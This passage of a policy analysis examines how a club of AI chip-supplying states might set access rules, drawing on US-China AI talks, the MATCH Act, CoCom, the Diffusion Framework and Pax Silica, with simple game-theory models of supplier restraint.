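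Much of the disagreement between Amodei and the MIRI researchers is over which outcome would be worst. If it is an autocracy with the best AI, admitting China to the core defeats the purpose. If it is an accident that no government can contain, leaving China out may make the arrangement useless. Amodei is closer to the second view than his coalition suggests. He writes that the most powerful systems may soon resemble weaponizable nuclear material and require more aggressive regulation. An unregulated Chinese developer would matter more as the rules became stricter.

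### An open club and its entry test

O'Keefe's Chips for Peace and Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement both begin with American allies but leave some doubt about whether a rival could later qualify. An open club would settle this by promising membership to any state that met the safety rules. The alternative is to require members to be democracies as well.

Such a test makes sense because a safety certificate covers what companies do with their models but does not cover a secret police force that buys the same chips. Courts, journalists and opposition parties also make it harder for a democratic government to hide a training run, so its certificates are probably more reliable.

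One objection to admitting only democracies is that an autocracy that can never join has no reason to regulate its developers for the club's sake. The rule would also exclude the Gulf monarchies, which have the money to build very large data centres. If they bought chips from another supplier, the club would lose their business and its influence over how they used AI.

Somebody would also have to decide which countries are democracies. Elections can be real but unfair, and a government can weaken its courts after joining the club. The founders would be reluctant to expel a supplier state for this, and might judge allies more leniently than other countries. Members that wanted to keep competitors out could use a vague test of values as a pretext.

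Amodei's plan suggests the narrower test of whether a state rejects AI-powered repression, which even a country without free elections could in principle do. Inspectors could look for specific practices, such as the use of autonomous weapons in policing. This is fairer than judging a whole political system, but many autocracies would still refuse.

Suppose a state values full access to chips at 10 and could get 30 percent of that value elsewhere, so it would lose 7 by staying out of the club. It would accept safety rules that it counts as a loss of 2. If the club also demands limits on surveillance, which the ruler counts as a loss of 6, joining would mean a total loss of 8, and the state would stay out. The club would then lose the safety rules as well, and the surveillance would continue on other chips. Refusing to supply the state might still be right if the club's chips would have made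 the repression much worse. The founders cannot always secure the safety rules and also avoid worsening repression, so in such a case they would have to choose which harm to prevent.

The open club's main weakness is doubt that its suppliers would sell to a rival that complied. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that Trump had taken "a very firm line" on chips, according to AsiaOne. Without China, the club would have the same gap as the democratic coalition. Importing states might find an open club easier to accept than the other designs, but the most powerful supplier would find the club's central promise very hard to make.

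### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have begun to discuss AI risks, but their talks fall far short of a shared core. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold intergovernmental talks during Trump's visit to China in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a first exchange took place in September as part of trade consultations. According to 聯合新聞網, Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led it. Putting trade negotiators in charge gives the talks senior attention but also makes it easier for either side to trade AI safety against tariffs.

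At their Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes China's foreign ministry as saying it respects the American wording. The two sides also differ on where the talks should lead. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that a ministry spokesman called the talks an "important pathway" for global governance and wanted the United Nations to play the central role.

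Even an incident channel requires some domestic regulation. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that each government would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. A likely example is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

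On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control of them, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

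Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This would go further than Xi's November 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control without any specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

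Trump's position is unclear. On the day he rejected "globalist regulation" at the summit, he also met Xi, and he then told Fox News that both of them wanted AI regulated for safety and would work together on sensible rules, according to 聯合新聞網's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*. He may accept a deal between two leaders while opposing an international regulator. That would favour a small core over a UN agency, but he has not endorsed limits on training or shared control of chips.

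The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. But three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, China's commerce ministry said the restrictions broke understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures. On 24 November, the ministry nonetheless extended its suspension of some curbs on mineral exports.

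American policy therefore already separates the two tasks that a core with China would combine. The United States works with allies to withhold chips and talks to China about accidents. These talks are much easier to negotiate than the MIRI agreement, and a timely warning about a runaway AI agent could be valuable to both countries. But they impose no penalty if China fails to regulate its developers.

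## How suppliers hold together, and what pulls them apart

When one chip supplier refuses a buyer, another may be able to fill the order. Whichever states a club admits, each member would therefore like the others to withhold goods from an excluded buyer while its own companies keep selling.

### The suppliers' dilemma

In this example, two states have companies that make competing chipmaking machines. The illustrative numbers below are one state's yearly gain or loss, counting both sales and security, compared with a world in which both sell freely.

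| | The other state restricts | The other state sells |
|---|---|---|
| **This state restricts** | 1 | −3 |
| **This state sells** | 4 | 0 |

Each state does better by selling, whatever the other does. So both sell and each gets 0, although each would get 1 if both held back.

Repetition can rescue them, because a state that sells this year may find that the other stops restricting next year. Let *g* be the one-time gain from selling while the other restricts, and *b* the benefit of joint restraint that the seller forfeits in every later period. The discount factor, *δ*, is the value today of one unit received a period from now. The forfeited benefits are worth *δb* + *δ²b* + …, which adds up to *δb*/(1 − *δ*). Restraint holds if this is at least as large as *g*, which means that

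*δ ≥ g/(g + b)*

In the table, *g* is 3 and *b* is 1, so the discount factor has to be at least 0.75. A government that values next year's benefits at 90 percent of this year's will restrict sales, but one that faces an election and values them at 60 percent will sell.

Slow detection makes restraint harder. If the other state takes two years to notice the sales, the seller collects its gain twice, and *δ²* has to reach 0.75, which requires a *δ* of about 0.87. Doubt about the future has a similar effect. If a government with a *δ* of 0.9 sees a one-in-five chance each year that the arrangement will collapse for unrelated reasons, its effective *δ* falls to 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, which is below the 0.75 needed for restraint even when detection takes only one year.

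The dilemma is sharpest where companies in different states make the same kind of product, such as etching tools or memory chips, because when one state refuses a sale, a company in another can take the order. ASML has no competitor in EUV machines, so a Dutch refusal to sell one doesn't send the order elsewhere. But the Dutch still bear the whole cost of a refusal that benefits every member.

### Who loses when controls tighten

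ASML expects 2026 revenue of €44 billion to €45 billion, with about 20 percent, or €9 billion, from China, according to the investor site aktiencheck.de's *ASML Aktie*. Chinese buyers accounted for about 15 percent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 percent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. By one estimate, Chinese plants now have at least 340 deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Controls that governments discuss for months before imposing can evidently raise sales before reducing them.

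Tokyo Electron of Japan and Applied Materials of the United States get an even larger share of their revenue from China than ASML does. Nvidia has less to lose because it has already given up most of its Chinese business. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October 2026. But the company has stopped selling the H200 there and tells investors to expect no revenue from the country. Samsung and SK hynix are exposed instead through their large memory plants in China, which lose value if the companies cannot bring in new tools.

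The competition for servicing work comes close to the table's example of one state restricting while the other sells. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American law bars Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from maintaining tools in China's advanced chip plants, while ASML and Tokyo Electron can still do so. Servicing in China brings in as much as a quarter of some companies' income. The American companies have a fair complaint about servicing, though ChinaTalk exaggerates in describing them as watching from the sidelines, given how much Applied Materials still earns in China.

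ASML would probably lose much less than €9 billion a year if the Dutch government tightened its controls. Its managers expect demand in 2027 and 2028 to exceed what it can build, so it could offer other customers many of the machines it had planned for China. For example, if a new rule ended half of its Chinese business and ASML replaced two thirds of that elsewhere, it would lose about €1.5 billion a year. It could not redirect its servicing work, because the machines it services in China are already installed there.

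Some of the loss would fall on countries with no say in the club. China makes about two thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and could not expand production without more DUV machines. Hindustan Times expects supplies of these chips to tighten if sales of the machines to China stop.

### CoCom and Wassenaar

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. It began work in 1950 without a treaty and eventually grew to 17 members, who agreed unanimously on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc and China. A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask for an exception, which any other member could veto. Exceptions helped to keep the group together because they let a government save an important contract without abandoning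 the list. The United States asked for many itself. It also applied pressure outside the committee through a 1951 law that allowed it to cut off aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc.

CoCom had trouble catching companies that cheated. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union equipment for milling quieter submarine propellers. The sales became public only in 1987, and Congress imposed sanctions on the companies the following year. A delay that long makes the gain from cheating much larger than in the simple formula.

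CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. Its members, now 42, agree by consensus on a list of arms and dual-use goods to control, but each makes its own licensing decisions, which the others cannot veto. Hsu and Reynolds (2024), in *Building a Silicon Consensus between the United States and Its Allies*, judge it inadequate for goods with both civilian and military uses, such as advanced chips. Its membership also weakens it. Taiwan is not a member, and Russia, which is, has used the consensus rule to block most additions to the list since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

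In 2024 several members stopped waiting for Russia and wrote matching controls on certain chip and quantum technologies into national law. The United States let exporters ship many of these goods without a licence to countries with equivalent controls, which gave governments a modest reward for adopting them.

CoCom and Wassenaar both required unanimity, but CoCom's members largely feared the same adversary, while Wassenaar's include a state to which other members want to restrict exports. A club that plans to admit China once it complies would risk the same problem. It could let China buy chips as a member without giving it a veto over the rules, though Beijing would have little reason to accept such terms.

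### How the Netherlands and Japan came to align

The Netherlands has kept EUV machines from China since 2019. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a partisan newsletter that favours leaving such matters to President Trump, recounts how this began. ASML was about to ship a Chinese customer a machine that contained too little American technology for Washington to block the shipment. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The export licence lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine.

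After the American controls of October 2022, Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell China many tools that American companies could not. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. From July, Japan required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and from September the Netherlands required them for ASML's more advanced DUV machines. Neither government named China in its rules. Each could present the controls as its own decision, which made them easier to defend at home and perhaps a little less provocative to Beijing.

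Washington then extended its own law to two older ASML models. In September 2024, ASML announced that the Dutch government had updated its export controls and would therefore take over licensing both. Amuse on X counts this as a success for negotiation. But the United States had acted first, so the Dutch were choosing between controlling the machines themselves and leaving the decision to Washington. That December, the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to more equipment but exempted countries with comparable controls, including the Netherlands and Japan.

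The resulting alignment is incomplete but has lasted. The ban on EUV machines has survived for seven years and several changes of government. The remaining disagreement is over older machines and the upkeep of those already in China.

### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026 to close that gap. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill would ban the sale of immersion DUV machines, the more capable kind, anywhere in China. It would also put all plants of five Chinese companies (SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei) under restrictions that cover spare parts and technical support.

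Under the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), American officials would have 150 days, extendable once by up to 90 days, to persuade allied suppliers to adopt controls with "the same practical effect". If an ally did not adopt them, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to that ally's equipment. The bill claims jurisdiction over foreign products with any American content. Commerce could lift its controls once the ally had adopted its own, but would have to restore them within 60 days of a finding that the ally had materially weakened them.

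The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) would allow 240 days, with an extension of up to 60 days. It would forbid officials to use the extension to accept weaker allied controls. The act would expire after five years.

The bill makes punishment in the repeated game almost automatic. An ally that loosened its controls could expect a response within weeks, whereas CoCom took years to uncover the Toshiba sales. But the bill punishes only allies, and gives the Netherlands no remedy if Washington decides to sell China something the Dutch would rather withhold.

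European politicians have noticed the imbalance. The Dutch lawmaker Bart Groothuis complained that Washington wanted to block European machines while letting American companies sell AI chips to China, according to Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). The article also cites the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, which points out that Europe's main security problem is Russia. If European governments fear China less than the United States does, joint restraint is worth less to them, so *b* is lower and they need more patience to keep restricting.

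The Dutch government called American control over its exports "unacceptable between partners", as Stanciuc reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which draws on Politico's reporting. Germany has its own stake, because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He also said that Europe's controls had no leakage, which is compatible with the American complaint about servicing because Dutch law permits that work.

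South Korea has less reason to object. The Senate text exempts existing plants in China from the countrywide ban if their owners are headquartered elsewhere, which should cover Samsung's and SK hynix's memory plants. The exemption works much like a CoCom exception written into law, though it would not cover new plants.

The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century, and Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval it needed, according to Eastland. The final text was not yet public, and reports differed on whether allies would get 150 days or eight months. Negotiators had replaced a ban on servicing with a requirement that companies get American permission. The administration had given technical advice in November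 without endorsing the bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that his priority was to get the measure out of the defence bill, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

It is less clear whether the bill would achieve much. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect China's advanced tools to stop working within a year without foreign servicing. But it also notes that most of the engineers who maintain them are Chinese and would stay in the country, so spare parts would be the larger problem. If China can keep the machines running, the allies would lose business through their restraint and gain little security.

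If allies quarrel over selling chips to a buyer that most of them already see as a security concern, the members of a conditional club may find it even harder to refuse chips to a harmless country that has only failed an inspection.

### A supplier that few states recognise

A club that controls chip fabrication needs Taiwan, but only about a dozen states recognise Taiwan as a country, and none of them is a main chip supplier. Taiwan has joined international bodies under other labels before. It entered the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", weeks after China became a member, and it takes part in some fisheries bodies as a "fishing entity". A chip club could similarly admit "export-control authorities" instead of states, which would avoid the question of sovereignty and still give Taiwan a vote. Taiwan could also copy the club's rules into its own law without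 joining. It needed no treaty to put Huawei and SMIC on its control list in 2025. But the most important chipmaking economy would then have no say in the rules it followed.

Hsu, a former Taiwanese legislator, and Reynolds want Taiwan to be an equal partner in a "technology security alliance" with the United States, Japan, South Korea and others. Members would consult one another on export controls and give companies notice of changes. Hsu and Reynolds also argue for selling China advanced AI chips under monitoring while keeping chipmaking machines in allied hands. China would then stay dependent on Taiwan, and that dependence may help deter an attack, an idea known as the silicon shield.

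By their argument, Taiwan's interests may differ from Washington's. The United States may see each chip sale to China as a danger, while Taiwan may see it as part of its defence. A club that sold chips to any state that followed its rules could therefore suit Taiwan better than permanently denying them to China, if China would accept rules that Taiwan had helped to write. Yet Taiwan also relies on American arms and support, which gives it a strong reason to follow Washington even if that somewhat weakens this defence.

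### Whether allies can rely on Washington

In June 2026, the United States gave its allies a new reason to doubt it by ordering Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* that the order labelled allies as adversaries. He had already heard foreign diplomats complain that Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to a Mythos model, was at first open only to American participants. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe.

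Washington lifted the restrictions on 30 June, but the Commerce Department can withdraw access again when it sees fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help set such controls instead of having them imposed.

The order matters to a chip club, even though it was brief and covered models rather than chips, because the club's most powerful member had treated close partners as outsiders at short notice. A Dutch minister who gives up sales to China today is counting on years of American cooperation. If that cooperation looks less certain, the minister will discount its benefits more heavily, as in the example where a one-in-five chance of collapse was enough to end restraint.

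European governments kept cooperating with Washington, however. The EU and several member states had signed up to Pax Silica only a week earlier, while they were still cut off from the models. The declaration does not appear to bind them, so they risked little by signing. Kerry counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects, which suggests that many governments are preparing to depend less on Washington while still cooperating with it.

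The MATCH Act could make American equipment policy more dependable even as it angers the allies. ChinaTalk observes that a future president could not undo controls that Congress wrote into law. An ally that tightened its own rules would then have less reason to fear that Washington would trade the controls away in a deal with Beijing. Amuse on X sees this rigidity as a defect because it limits the concessions a president could offer an ally.

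### Who decides, and who pays

A permanent club would have to settle how it adopts restrictions, and each of the likely rules has a different weakness.

| Decision rule | Who can stop a new restriction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Any member | One member can keep a gap open to protect its sales |
| Weighted vote | A large enough minority | A member that loses the vote may ignore it |
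| US lead | Washington | Allies comply grudgingly, and Washington may change course |

Under a weighted vote, the United States might have 35 votes out of 100, Taiwan 20, and the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea 15 each, with 65 needed to act. The United States would need at least two other members to act, while the other four could act without it. No member would have a formal veto, but if the Netherlands lost a vote by 85 to 15, the Dutch government would still decide whether ASML got its licence. Bradford, Li and Waxman, in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, expect the EU to keep relying largely on national measures even as it seeks a common strategy. An EU promise would therefore mean little unless the Dutch government agreed with it.

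The default outcome of a vote matters as much as the majority required. If every member must approve each sale, a single supplier can shut out a country that has met all the rules. A certified country is much better protected when it receives chips unless a majority objects. The club could reasonably require consensus for its general standards, which members would rarely negotiate, and use weighted votes to suspend a particular buyer. American leadership would remain useful in an emergency, when a shipment might leave before members could vote.

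Compensation could make members more willing to accept decisions that reduce their sales. In the illustrative example, a payment of 1 a year that ends after a breach raises *b* from 1 to 2 and lowers the required discount factor from 0.75 to 0.6. Finding other buyers for the restricted goods may work better. If that cuts *g* from 3 to 1, a discount factor of 0.5 is enough. A guarantee that American, Korean or Taiwanese chipmakers would buy ASML's unsold machines might cost very little while demand exceeds supply but a great deal in a slump.

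Under both versions of the MATCH Act, officials would assess incentives for allies, and the Senate version describes "positive incentives" as part of the best path to agreement. Neither version specifies what the incentives would be or who would pay for them. Any compensation fund would also have to estimate what companies would have sold without the controls. Bernstein, an investment firm, estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to Hindustan Times. ASML and Tokyo Electron would have lost some of those customers even without the controls, and taxpayers in other member states would object to covering those losses.

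## Chip-access rules and coalitions tried since 2025

Since January 2025, governments have tried several parts of a supplier club separately. The United States has repeatedly and unilaterally rewritten the terms on which other countries can buy advanced chips. It also leads Pax Silica, whose members have no common rule about who may buy chips. No supplier state has yet refused chips to a country because of that country's AI safety laws, so compensating suppliers for such refusals has not come up.

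### Quotas for most of the world

The Biden administration came closest to a worldwide access condition in its last week in office. On 13 January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which expanded American controls on AI chips and model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records. The framework put countries into three groups. Eighteen allies and partners, among them Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Germany, could buy advanced chips almost freely. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could expect a refusal, as could Macau. All other countries belonged to a middle group, whose buyers faced these limits:

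| Buyer in the middle group | Limit, in H100s | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A company placing small orders | About 1,700 a year | A declaration |
| All larger buyers in one country together | About 50,000 from 2025 to 2027 | An American licence |
| The same buyers, if their government had an arrangement with Washington | About 100,000 | Export controls and technology security in line with American policy |
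| A company with "national" approved status | About 320,000 by the end of 2027 | Strict physical, cyber and supply-chain security |
| A company with "universal" approved status | 7% of its worldwide AI compute in any one country | The same security, headquarters in the top group, and at least 75% of its compute there |

American export law scores chips by total processing performance (TPP), which reflects the speed and precision of their calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the country quota of 790 million TPP equalled about 50,000 H100s, half as many as the Colossus 1 data centre held. The quota covered three years of a country's purchases, except those by buyers who qualified for one of the other routes.

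Quotas would have let Washington adjust the penalty instead of only granting or refusing chips. Under the framework, governments could also earn more chips by helping to keep chips and model weights away from US adversaries. Most AI safety standards would include protecting weights against theft, but they would also require tests for dangerous capabilities, which the framework did not. The framework also set no criteria that a country could meet to enter the top group.

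That group included all five main supplier states, but Washington alone chose its members and left out several countries it was otherwise courting. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* notes that India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates objected to the idea that they had to stay at least a generation behind the frontier.

### What remains of the framework

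Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and told its officials not to enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) cites protests from industry and from American partners and allies as background to the decision. The announcement did not repeal the framework, and its text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. Companies could not be sure which parts still applied, particularly where the text had codified older guidance.

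A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, formally repealed most of the framework. It removed the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights, the exceptions for close allies and small orders, and the approved status for data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule is "interim", meaning it already binds companies while the bureau takes comments until 19 January 2027.

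The Diffusion Framework extended the foreign direct product rule from certain countries and companies to every destination, and Morrison Foerster points out that the bureau has kept this extension. A chip made in Taiwan with American tools therefore falls under American law even when it is shipped to Kenya, although the seller would ordinarily need no licence. This matters a great deal for a chip club because Washington already has the jurisdiction to impose a safety condition on every importing state, though it would have to add a licence requirement to do so.

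The quotas never took effect, so nobody knows whether governments would have changed their policies to get bigger ones. The protests are evidence, though, that a public ranking offends countries in the middle even before it limits their chip supply. A club that published certificates would face the same problem.

### Chips for investment, and chips for a fee

Trump was in Saudi Arabia on the day his administration dropped the framework, and he soon pursued a deal with the United Arab Emirates instead. Under preliminary terms that the press reported that month, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, ten times the framework's ordinary three-year quota. About a fifth would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and the rest to American companies operating in the country. In return, the UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large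 as its own and to bring its technology-security rules closer to American ones.

The first approvals were much smaller. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting conditions. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* reports that in February 2026 G42 announced an assurance framework designed for Pax Silica's compliance demands, so the company evidently expected more such conditions.

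By late 2026, American law gave the Emirates privileged access to chips. Most shipments there still needed a licence, but officials presumed approval, and buyers on an approved list needed none, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The Emirati case shows that a government will accept outside security conditions, and pay for them, to get large quantities of chips. It is weaker evidence that a government would accept rules on AI development, because a company can guard its server halls and file reports without its government regulating any models, and because the Emirates had unusual amounts of money to offer.

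China got access on different terms. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to judge licence applications for H200-class chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. Exporters had to show that American customers would not go short, sell China no more than half the volume of each chip that they sold at home, and have the chips tested in the United States. Buyers had to check who used the chips. A 25 percent tariff introduced at the same time applied when the chips entered the United States on their way to China. This gave the government a share of each sale without an export tax, which the American constitution forbids.

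These terms protected American supply and limited military use, but they did not require China to regulate AI. China's access to chips did not depend on whether it had a law on testing frontier models. The policy also led to little trade, since Chinese companies ordered few H200s.

In March 2026 the press reported a draft that would have required American approval for almost all exports of advanced AI chips, including those to allies. The requirements depended on the size of the order:

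- Up to about 1,000 GB300s, officials would do only a simple review.
- Buyers planning larger clusters would need clearance in advance, and might have to disclose their business or accept American visits to the site.
- If one company wanted more than 200,000 in one country, the host government would have to promise strict security and invest in American AI.

The Commerce Department withdrew the draft that same month, and nothing like its worldwide licence requirement has replaced it. Still, the top bracket came closer to a club's access condition than anything since the Diffusion Framework, because it applied to every country without sorting them in advance and required a commitment from a government. The commitment it required was investment, but a club could have added a law on dangerous models.

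### The rule of November 2026

The rule that repealed the Diffusion Framework also created new licence requirements. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. The Treasury, which leads the AI talks with China, wrote the rule with the National Security Council and so also has partial control over chip access.

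Suppose a Malaysian company orders several thousand advanced chips for a data centre. Its supplier needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia, one of five countries where the bureau thinks the risk of diversion is higher than normal (the others are Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil). An American-owned data centre in the same city would be exempt if the exporter filed reports. The supplier must also ask about the data centre's customers. It needs a licence on a second ground if companies with headquarters or parents in China or other listed countries will get more than 12 million TPP of computing power in total. That is about 750 H100s, far fewer than it takes to train a frontier model. If the data centre won't identify its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows the answer.

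The obligations continue after delivery. A data centre that installs its chips lawfully and later rents too many to a Chinese company needs permission for the change, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* explains. Data centres that already served such customers had 90 days to get a licence or risk restrictions on future exports, so the rule links the use of old chips to the supply of new ones. An AI safety rule could work the same way, for instance by banning unreported training runs on the chips, although inspectors would find that much harder to check than a customer's nationality.

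The Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or by blacklisting companies, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. The import restrictions would resemble the import bar that Trager and colleagues proposed for states that fail to regulate AI, but they would apply to states that fail to police chips.

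Buyers would have trouble predicting how officials will apply these rules. Legal 500 notes that the bureau has not said which factors will decide data-centre applications. The bureau also claims that an older control always covered data centres where a Chinese company was the main remote user, and it advises companies that read the law more narrowly to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims contestable. Following a rule as written gives a buyer little protection if the supplier can reinterpret it after the buyer has spent billions on a data centre. A chip club would need to publish its interpretations in advance if it wanted governments to invest in complying.

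### How Pax Silica grew

The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* counts 25 signatories by August 2026. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January, India in February, and Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway in the spring. Germany, Greece, Portugal, Kazakhstan and six Latin American countries signed in June, around a second summit in Washington. Italy joined at the end of July.

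The European Commission also signed for the EU in June. Its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty and links it to a new European chips law. That fits a government that wants more suppliers and more plants at home, though it is a slightly odd use of a coalition led from Washington. The coalition had 26 signatories, including the EU, when The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* described it in November.

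The Atlantic Council describes Taiwan and the Netherlands, two of the five main supplier states, as partners in Pax Silica that have not signed. Taiwan attended the launch as a guest, and the Dutch had held out despite repeated American approaches. Pax Silica expanded to Paraguay and El Salvador without the signatures of Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, or the Netherlands, the only country that makes EUV machines. This gap is tolerable for a supply-security pact because both countries take part in its work, but a club that rationed chips would need their consent to every important decision.

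Taiwan is easier to include in American export rules than in the coalition, because the rules can cover it without a decision on whether it is a state. The Diffusion Framework named Taiwan in its top group, and the November 2026 rule lets Taiwanese chip designers qualify for "authorised" status alongside those from close allies.

Ten participants went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the Emirates and the United Kingdom. The Financial Times expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within days, as 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) reports, though some EU members worried that Washington's rules were too broad and might limit their freedom to regulate technology. This smaller group inside a larger coalition looks a little like the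 core of a hybrid regime, but it lacks the duties that would make it one.

### What the signatories promised

The original declaration, which NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* prints in full, consists almost entirely of beliefs and intentions. The signatories "encourage" joint projects in areas from minerals to frontier models, "support" a trusted group of AI vendors and "seek" secure data centres. They recognise that enforcement needs coordination, but each keeps its own policies on sensitive technology. The text has no voting rule, inspections, penalties or procedure for admitting or expelling members.

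Its sentence on access is also weak. The signatories will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, but they never define a trusted partner. An importing state that signed could not use this sentence to demand a shipment of chips.

The declaration hardly mentions AI safety. It calls trustworthy systems essential to security and prosperity, but elsewhere it connects trust with networks and data centres that countries of concern do not control. Equipment could meet this description and still run a chatbot that helped a terrorist make a pathogen. The declaration does not mention testing models, reporting dangerous capabilities or keeping people in control of AI.

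The San Francisco text is more specific about what members want to protect. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces its definition of sensitive technologies, which includes those whose "unauthorized transfer or misuse" could seriously threaten the participants' security. "Misuse" could cover a dangerous model, but the rest of the definition concerns theft and hostile acquisition. The signatories did not adopt a common control list or a shared licensing policy. They proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience. According to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), the participants discussed what these groups could deliver in six months, so members may have more concrete results by mid-2027.

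The coalition's only text devoted to AI policy favours lighter regulation. In June, 35 countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, including some that had not signed the main declaration, such as Bahrain. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), it commits them to pro-growth policies over strict rules on AI. Middle East AI News reports that they also agreed to widen access to computing power and to explore exporting AI systems together. A signatory could still test the few most dangerous models, since rules that narrow would leave nearly all of its AI industry unaffected. But a government that wanted to avoid even those rules could cite the statement in its defence.

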